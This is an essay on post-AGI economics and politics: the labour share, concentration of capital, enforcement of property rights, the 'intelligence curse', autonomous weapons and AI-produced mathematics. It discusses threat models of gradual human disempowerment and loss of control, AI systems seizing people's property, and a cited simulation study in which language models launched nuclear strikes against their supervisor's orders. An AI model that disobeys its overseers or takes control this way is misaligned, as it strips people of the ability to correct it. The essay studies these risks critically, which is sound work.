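The economist Brian Albrecht argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a labour share of zero requires much stronger assumptions than a low one. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must grow forever, so that its income eventually far exceeds what workers still earn.

In the example above, workers earned half of all income when compute was scarce, even though machines could replace every one of them. Their share fell because compute kept growing. Perfect substitution is therefore not enough by itself to reduce workers' share, although Albrecht suggests it is. The important question is whether compute could keep growing like this indefinitely.

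Albrecht doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero. People invest in a machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Suppose AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mainly because better hardware comes out, and savers want a return of 3%. Every new machine then has to earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. If returns drop below that, capital stops growing. Capital's share of income might then rise from its historical 30–40% to 70–80% and settle there, leaving workers with 20–30%.

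Albrecht's objection to Restrepo's assumption of limitless compute is fair, but obsolescence may slow the growth of compute less than Albrecht suggests. Chips lose their value quickly partly because new ones do more for the same money, so total compute can keep growing while investors write off last year's chips. Land and energy look like firmer limits, and limits on them could also make food expensive.

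It may not matter much whether labor's share of income reaches zero. Trammell notes that a share that stayed below 5% would have most of the same consequences for inheritance and for who influences the future, which would depend largely on who owned the machines.

### The evidence from 2026

The most detailed American data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. AI had not caused widespread job losses: between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

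The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report that young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110). The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more dismissals or lower basic pay. It was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work.

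Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who examined an earlier version of the study, consider its diagnosis flawed and don't accept its figures as an early warning about AI.

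Similarly, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer permanent contracts are also ending. Total employment at firms that report using AI intensively is not significantly different from employment elsewhere.

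The evidence from Canada is less clear. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. According to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, growth was weaker for people under 30, but also for people without a degree. Mehdi and Frenette couldn't separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. Weak hiring is not a reliable sign of AI's effects either. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians in general, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring.

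These studies are mainly about jobs, while *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) looks at pay and the labour share. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so wages rise if automation increases output per worker by more than enough to offset the fall in the share. The American share, though fairly steady over the past century, fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

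That estimate assumes that markets are competitive and that labour's share falls because technology improves. If the share falls because dominant firms can charge more or pay less, workers earn less. The estimate is also an average, so some workers may lose even if the average rises. And it can't hold all the way down to a labour share of zero, because the wage would then be zero for any given amount of capital per worker.

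None of these figures come from an economy close to full automation. In June 2026 DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concluded that studies could not yet determine even AI's present effect on total employment, because firms' use of AI was still modest and too little time had passed. High wages during the transition would not show that people could still earn a living after it, either. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn unusually high pay because they are the last bottleneck, but they lose this premium when AI learns the last of those tasks.

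## Would owning the machines keep people in charge?

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, as Restrepo expects after AGI, nearly all income will go to the owners of compute, robots and land. Today those owners are people, or companies and governments that people own or run. Humanity might therefore end up living on income from these assets without doing any work.

Davidson makes this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages will disappear but gives several reasons why people would keep the money. The simplest is that AI systems may not earn wages either. A firm doesn't pay its accounting software, so the software has no money to buy the firm with.

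If the law changed so that AI systems could keep what they earned, copying would hold down their pay. If an AI accountant earned $5 an hour and needed $1 of compute, running more copies would be profitable until the pay had dropped close to $1. At that wage, an AI could cover its compute but would have nothing left to invest. If some AI systems still earned more than they needed, governments could tax that income at over 50% and give the money to people.

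Owners wouldn't have to be clever investors, because AI systems could invest for them. Davidson thinks this would fail only if those systems were badly misaligned. But he doesn't claim everyone would benefit, since only a small fraction of people own much capital.

### Which people would own everything?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask how unequal such an economy would become. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth keeps concentrating unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

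In the past, capital and labour have been complements, so more of one made the other more valuable. A carpenter with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. When the rich bought more machines, each machine earned less, while workers earned more because they had more machines to work with. Inequality that came from piling up capital therefore tended to correct itself. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the American economy.

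Full automation would remove this correction, because machines would no longer need workers to be useful. Owners could keep adding machines without pushing up anyone's wages.

Ownership is already unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in listed companies, Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares and the poorer half own 1%. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Much of poorer households' wealth is housing, which an automated economy might have little use for. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be more useful to such an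 economy because it could hold solar panels.

The gap would then widen, because people who reinvest most of their income pull ahead of those who spend it, and the best investments are often closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, almost everything would end up with the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, and especially with those who saved the most. Poor countries would also stop catching up, because they have grown mainly by importing machines and methods that make better use of their workers.

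Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this, and it would be hard to enforce. If an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax, she can put all her new investment in the other. She will then have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%.

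So even if Davidson is right that people would own the whole economy, most of them might own very little of it.

### Did owning the land save the aristocracy?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that even the rich could keep their position. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he compares humanity with the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. Most economic activity then was farming, and according to ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), a series on a history blog, land was both the main form of wealth and the main source of income. Aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they were ideally placed to buy the factories and railways. Yet within one or two centuries they were a minor force at best, even in countries that had no political revolution.

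Millidge's explanation is that growth came from new kinds of capital. A factory could earn far more than a field, and its owner could use the profits to build another factory. Landlords could have sold their fields and invested in industry, but they would have had to know which of many unfamiliar businesses to back. They also couldn't charge a factory owner everything a site was worth, because he knew much more about his likely profits than they did. Farm rents had been easier to set, since harvests were fairly predictable and a landlord could take nearly everything the tenant didn't need to live on.

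Some of the new wealth therefore went to newcomers, who reinvested it. Millidge argues that in a growing economy, even losing 1% to newcomers in each round of investment would eventually dilute the original owners' share. At that rate, they would still have half of their original share after 69 rounds. But Millidge guesses that owners actually keep less than 50% each round, and even at 50% they would have only 3% left after five rounds.

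British history fits this account only partly. Landowners didn't ignore the new economy. Ben Southwood of the magazine *Works in Progress* argues, according to the Hoover Institution, that a Parliament of landowners passed thousands of acts to untangle their own property rights, which freed land for investment and helped private companies build roads and canals. Landowners still had great power in Parliament a century after the first large cotton mills opened. Their rents fell sharply only after the 1870s, when cheap American grain arrived. Political changes caused much of the rest of their decline. By 1884 most men could vote, and later Parliaments taxed inherited estates more heavily and ended the House of Lords' power to block most laws.

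Some readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors, and asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Millidge thinks many aristocrats' descendants live better than they would have without industrialisation. He expects something similar for people in an AI economy, at least for a long time. They would be richer than today but disempowered in relative terms, because their share of economic power would shrink rapidly.

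A bigger problem with the comparison is that industrialists and workers wanted money and votes for themselves, whereas aligned AI systems would be working for their owners. One commenter suggested imagining an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would probably have done much better. Similarly, Trammell and Patel point out that new fortunes today go partly to company founders, and that this source of turnover among the wealthy disappears if the founders are AI systems that somebody owns.

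Millidge's argument therefore depends on AI systems that can build up wealth independently of people. He sees little direct economic reason to create them, but he thinks they will probably emerge anyway, through research, malicious use or a gradual increase in autonomy.

### What if the economy grows faster than people's wealth?

A simple calculation shows how quickly people could lose their share. Suppose they own everything at first, and their wealth grows by 5% a year while the total wealth of an AI-run economy grows by 20%. After t years, the share that people own is

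(1.05 / 1.20)^t

People's share of the economy is 26% after 10 years and 1.8% after 30. By then people are more than four times as rich as when they started, but the economy is 237 times as large.

The calculation assumes that people can't earn the economy's average return. If their wealth grew by 19% instead of 5%, they would still own 78% after 30 years. As long as people own everything, their combined return equals the average. Some may earn less than others, but humanity's share can shrink only if some wealth goes to an owner that isn't a person.

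Kulveit, citing Millidge, thinks passive owners would struggle to keep up. Investors usually earn an average return by buying an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company. But in a rapid transition, much of the growth may come from companies that are too new to be in the index or still private. In a 2026 interview, Patel suggested that the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything partly because, before index funds, it was easy to miss the few businesses that produced most of the growth. Trammell replied that private companies make up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long.

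Trammell's reply seems right about the present, but it is less reassuring if the economy might produce a new generation of giant companies every few years. Still, difficulty in investing doesn't by itself favour AI. Rules that keep ordinary people out of private companies would presumably keep most AI systems out too, and the gains would go to well-connected people.

Spending may matter more than access. If someone earns a 20% return and spends three quarters of it, their wealth grows by only 5%, while an organisation with no living costs can reinvest everything. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) considers a world in which AI systems operate independently and compete with people for land and energy. People might be tempted to sell what they own, because each sale could look like a good deal. They would be less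 patient than the AI systems, which could also offer a higher price because they would use the resources more profitably.

People could also lose control of wealth without any AI disobeying its instructions. Kulveit gives the example of a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge because he trusts them more than people to keep to its mission. The foundation keeps the patents on its discoveries and reinvests the income. Even if he later changes his mind, nobody can redirect the money. On paper, the foundation may look like part of the human economy, but no person receives its income or decides how to use it.

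Such foundations could become very large. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and charities that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 20% could obey this rule and still grow by about 15%. Legislatures can end such arrangements. One or two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which kept land in one family for generations. People could do something similar only if they had kept enough political power.

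### Who would enforce the owners' rights?

An owner's power also depends on others respecting the ownership. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit describes a typical property right as a row in a database run by a state or a company. The right matters only because the state is willing and able to enforce it. Economists who take secure property for granted are therefore assuming a lot about who governs.

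Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. Another commenter on his post answered that without wages, people who lost their savings would have nothing to fall back on.

Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether people could enforce their rights against AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. They point out that the most intelligent have not always decided who owned what, and that people could threaten to switch off the computers. But if the gap in intelligence became too large, they think people might be no more able to assert ownership than a two-year-old among adults.

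In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it implausible that AI would become so capable and yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. He considers a loss of control more realistic. If abundance did arrive, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably, and he asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone's material wants were met. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily if people keep both their capital and control of their decisions, but that there is little reason to assume they will. He adds that AI systems might respect one another's property while seizing people's, since rich groups with little power have often had their property seized.

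Davidson could reply that aligned AI systems wouldn't seize anything. That is a good answer to the fear that machines will rob their owners, but a human government could also use obedient AI to take what it wanted.

### Comfort without control

If courts still protect small investors and AI systems invest honestly for them, people wouldn't need much capital to live well. At 20% a year, $10,000 grows to about $2.4 million in 30 years, if the owner can afford not to touch it. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He concedes that great wealth can turn into political power, which is a better reason than envy to worry about such inequality.

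A small shareholder would have little say in what the economy did. Millidge notes that investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and that their control is mostly limited to preventing the worst abuses. AI managers who worked faster and in unfamiliar industries would be even harder to supervise. Someone with a controlling stake and an honest AI adviser could do much more, so ownership might preserve real influence for a few thousand people while giving millions of others only an income.

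Others would have no income from capital. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt overall. Without wages, these people would have to rely on charity or on a government that no longer needed their work.

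## Would states still serve citizens they no longer need?

Elections would give a democratic state a reason to support people who had neither wages nor capital, because a government that let them go hungry would lose the next one. But a defeated government leaves office partly because officials, police officers and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence on people has done more than voting to make states serve them.

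### Why rulers had to bargain

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England was at war with France and had angered his subjects with heavy taxes. To get more money, his government promised not to levy such taxes again without the common consent of the realm. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, many of them soldiers who had been too poor to qualify before the war.

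Rulers also need people to cooperate without being forced. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that most people pay their taxes more or less willingly, as long as they think others are paying too and the government is keeping its promises. A state that had to coerce every taxpayer would spend much of its tax revenue on collection. Even dictatorships need skilled workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, after two generations of investment in schools and the rule of law.

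States don't always treat citizens well when they need them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that many governments built primary schools after violent unrest to teach children obedience. A British law of 1918 gave the vote to many women over 30 but to none of the younger women, who had done most of the work in the munitions factories. A state's dependence on its citizens gives them something to bargain with, but they still have to organise and use it.

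### Taxes and the "intelligence curse"

Rich countries now get much of their revenue by taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise, as a fraction of GDP. It can be written as

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP at a labour share of 60%, but only 9.5% at a labour share of 10%.

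Irwin and colleagues worry that governments would run short of money. A tax on AI could prevent this, but it wouldn't solve the problem that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people largely because they profit from it. A state that builds a school gets some of the money back when the pupils grow up and pay tax, and a company that offers good wages attracts staff it needs. If AI did the work, neither investment would earn a return.

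The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up worse governed than others, partly because governments funded by resource revenue don't have to bargain with taxpayers.

AI might have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives a sensible ruler a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. AI could also eventually replace the engineers, clerks and soldiers whom an oil state still needs. But much of the income from AI may go to countries that are already stable democracies, unlike most countries that struck oil.

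One reader of the series objected that such economic pressures are weak and slow, and that a coup or AI propaganda would probably take away people's power first. The authors replied that slow pressures can have sudden effects in a crisis, as when the world wars quickly changed how states worked. They added that leaders who can see where their interests lie don't need to wait for competitive pressure before acting. This is a fair reply, but citizens can also see what is coming and might act while the state still needs them.

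### What oil has done to governments

Research on oil and democracy is the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse. Michael Ross's 2001 study, which has almost 4,000 citations according to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, found that oil makes countries less democratic. But oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, if no other industry can survive under it.

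To get around these problems, Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. Many of the results even suggested that resources had made countries more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per person a year until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until around 1970, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took over the oil fields, mostly between 1973 and 1976, and began to collect the money themselves.

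Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as those without. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers.

Andersen and Ross also criticise how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the histories of 53 resource-rich states. Most of these states became more democratic over time, so Haber and Menaldo counted 45 of them as helped or unaffected by their resources. But countries without oil became much more democratic over the same period. Without comparing the two groups, nobody can tell whether oil had slowed democratisation in the resource-rich states.

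Oil did no visible harm until governments received the money, which fits the theory that rulers listen less when they have their own income. This timing also suggests that the intelligence curse would mainly affect countries whose governments collected a lot of money from AI. If foreign AI companies kept the profits, a government would instead be too poor to support its citizens.

However, these findings are about dictatorships that failed to become democracies. They don't show that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships, which is what people in today's democracies would have to fear from AI. Venezuela was a democracy for about four decades and then stopped being one while it still depended on oil. Norway, by contrast, had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades when it found oil, and it has remained one.

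### Comfortable citizens with little power

Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the United Nations puts in its highest category of human development, along with Norway. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 9 per 1,000 by 2010.

Oil money doesn't guarantee such progress. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and child mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

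Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear an uprising. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south, and built clinics and schools while his army fought the rebels. If they are right, the Gulf states are less reassuring about AI than their living standards suggest. Their rulers didn't need taxes from their subjects, but they did need to keep them from revolting. A ruler whose AI systems could prevent any revolt wouldn't have that reason to share the money.

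Comfort also hasn't brought Gulf citizens much political power. Saudis can't vote out their king, who appoints both the cabinet and the national assembly. Kuwait had an elected parliament that could obstruct the government, until the emir suspended it in 2024. Norwegians have both comfort and power, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person and the ability to replace the government that manages it. But Norway still collects most of its revenue from other sources and depends on its people's work, so it doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens.

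The Gulf is also a problem for the theory that being needed gives people power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. These economies would collapse without migrant workers, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens. Employers can easily replace any one of them, and the government can deport those who organise. People who compete with AI for work might lose their bargaining power in the same way, long before the economy could do without them.

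### Pensioners and the power of votes

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the theory. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but democratic governments try hard to please them. In most years since 2011, the British state pension has risen by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%.

A guaranteed income may even make people more powerful. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that older Americans were once less active in politics than younger ones, and that Social Security, the federal pension, helped make them the most active age group. It gave them the money and free time to take part, and a benefit to defend. Her argument is an important reply to the worry about burden shifting, in which citizens who live on state payments lose leverage over the state. They might instead become a large and determined group of voters.

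But pensioners have allies among workers, whom the state still needs. Workers also tend to think that pensioners earned their pensions, which nobody could say of a generation that had never worked. Working-age people without jobs can also vote, but they often receive less than pensioners, and on stricter conditions.

If nobody worked, people who depended on the state would be a majority and wouldn't need workers as allies. As long as elections decided who governed, they could probably vote themselves a good living. We can't infer from the example of pensioners whether elections would still decide who governed, because a government that cancelled an election today would need help from soldiers and officials, who might refuse.

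### Soldiers who can't refuse

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways armies and police forces restrain a government. The government can't treat them, or the people they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse a particular order. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

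Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. Other commanders carried out the order, and a military court sent him to prison. He could have stopped the operation only if enough other officers had also refused.

A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would need few people to enforce its orders. It might also detect protests early enough to prevent them. That would weaken the threat of revolution, which is the last resort of people who can't change their government by voting.

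Armed forces are moving towards machines for military reasons. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and bring the military's scattered drone projects together.

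This is still far from an army without soldiers. The planners want drones for fighting other armies, and one of their first tasks is to set up careers in robotics for service members. Congress also has to authorise a new command of this kind, although according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The plan is relevant mainly because it shows how a state could come to need fewer soldiers without anyone intending to weaken its citizens.

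International law doesn't yet prevent this. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

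Even if the talks on autonomous weapons produce a binding agreement, it might do little for protesters. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and similar unrest. A government could obey the treaty and still use autonomous weapons against its own protesters.

Any treaty would also be hard to enforce. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall that the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from the outside, but only one was banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors have no comparable way to check what an AI system will do.

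A ruler also can't be sure that AI forces would obey. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 language models in simulated crises, in which models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and results from a simulation may not hold in a real war. But this kind of disobedience would protect nobody. Citizens would benefit only if AI forces reliably refused the orders that a decent soldier would refuse, and the government that bought them might not want them to.

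### Judges and officials who can't bend the rules

Laws affect people through officials, who can use their judgement in applying them. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, so merciful juries often valued the goods at 39. But for decades, officials in the American South cruelly used their judgement of literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting. An AI system that treated everyone alike would have prevented both the mercy and the discrimination.

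Kulveit and colleagues see why governments would want AI officials, which could work day and night and, if successfully controlled, wouldn't take bribes or build rival centres of power. The danger is that nobody would be able to notice or resist a bad policy. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation rather than modern AI. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and sent out bills for supposed overpayments with little human checking. More than 400,000 people received unlawful demands. Many had irregular work, so a clerk looking at their payslips could have seen the mistake. Court cases eventually forced the government to back down, but that check relied on human judges and lawyers.

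AI has already helped write laws and decide cases. In January 2023 a Colombian judge included answers from ChatGPT in a ruling on whether an insurer had to pay for an autistic child's treatment. Later that year the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, which he said would make public contracts free of corruption. People kept the formal authority in all three cases.

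Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of authority to become less meaningful as politicians rely on AI systems to choose, write and explain the laws. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sees little wrong with this if the AI is well aligned, since it would be more competent than people and perhaps better motivated. He suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Such an AI could explain a tax code and find the errors in a debt notice like those sent under Robodebt, which is more help than most people can now afford. But the AI couldn't make a government listen to a person the government no longer needed.

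### Would leaders lose control too?

If a state no longer needed taxpayers, soldiers or officials, someone would still be giving orders to its AI systems. This is why Davidson expects power concentration rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It could happen without a coup, if business owners and politicians let competition continue until they were the only people who still had power.

Davidson suggests that even if competition between states then became fierce, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems fought, and afterwards control whatever those systems had won.

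A commenter on Davidson's post draws a comparison with medieval kings, who had great power in name but relied on their nobles. The nobles in turn needed a king to settle their disputes, but they lost that reason for having one when later kings gained the absolute power they had long claimed. A ruler served only by machines might likewise be useful to nobody. This would be dangerous for the ruler if the machines had purposes of their own, but aligned AI wouldn't need a reason to keep its ruler.

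For leaders to lose control of AI that does what its developers want, several things would probably have to be true together:

- **They couldn't judge the decisions made in their name.** Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might be able to review AI decisions only with the help of more AI.
- **They wouldn't get, or wouldn't want, honest warnings.** Their advisers might flatter them, or their AI systems might serve the institution rather than the person in charge of it.
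- **There would be too many leaders to agree on a change of course.** In the scenario Davidson builds against his own view, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, so hundreds of powerful people would have to cooperate.
- **Taking back control would cost more than they were willing to pay.** They might fear defeat by a rival, while losing control slowly would leave them rich and safe.

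These conditions are all plausible, and leaders in a tense rivalry might meet the last one fairly easily. But each makes the outcome less likely than power concentration, which requires only that most people lose their leverage. So Davidson seems right about which danger is greater. Whether he is right matters to everyone else because human rulers can change their minds, quarrel or die, and any of these might give people a chance to regain some power.

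## What happens to human understanding when AI does the science?

A government that wanted to check its AI systems' advice about a vaccine or a power grid would need somebody who understood the science. Today it can ask university researchers. If AI did nearly all the research, there might be nobody qualified to ask, and people would have lost a kind of influence that depends on neither wages nor votes.

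The argument has four steps. AI systems produce results faster than people can absorb them. Since a machine will probably reach any given result first, fewer people spend ten years learning a subject deeply. With fewer experts, the scientific community becomes less able to tell good research from bad, or to insist that it change direction. Eventually much of civilisation's knowledge is stored in computer files and nobody understands it, so people have to accept it, along with whatever the AI systems propose to study next.

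The best places to test this are mathematics and theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do and how fast. In both fields, AI already produces results faster than people can read them.

### Having, trusting and understanding a result

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust the drug, but they didn't understand it, so they couldn't say why it also irritated the stomach, which Vane's discovery helped to explain.

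Having a theorem means that a proof of it exists somewhere. Trusting it means having good reason to think the proof contains no mistake. Understanding it means being able to explain why it is true and use the idea on other problems. These three used to come together, because one person had to understand a proof to write it and another had to understand it to check it. Even so, no mathematician can check everything, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

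People could lose their understanding of a theorem even before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Few people ever understood all of it, and some of them worried that they would die before anyone wrote a shorter version. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. It gave people much more reason to trust the theorem but probably didn't help them understand it.

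### A year of proofs

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when algebraic formulas can be run backwards, is false in three or more dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

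In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems in a single night. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also pointed out that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

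Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch had trouble keeping his posts current. In October, OpenAI found a way of multiplying large tables of numbers whose work grows as n^2.25, where n is the number of rows. Gasarch thought this might be the best possible, and planned to take the idea seriously if nobody improved on it for "a long time", by which he meant 23 or 35 days. In November, OpenAI proved that it was the best possible. Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove this.

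On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge published no readable paper with it, explaining that the paper was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary. Someone who read 20 pages every working day would still need about twelve years to finish. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

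Some of these results are much easier to grasp. Anyone who knows the algebra can quickly confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. There may also be less to understand in the Riemann proof than its length suggests. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to map the fields of mathematics the proof draws on. Zador notes that mathematicians have so far found nothing in it that amounts to a new branch of their subject. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares the approach to the brute force with which a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

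### How people can trust a proof nobody has read

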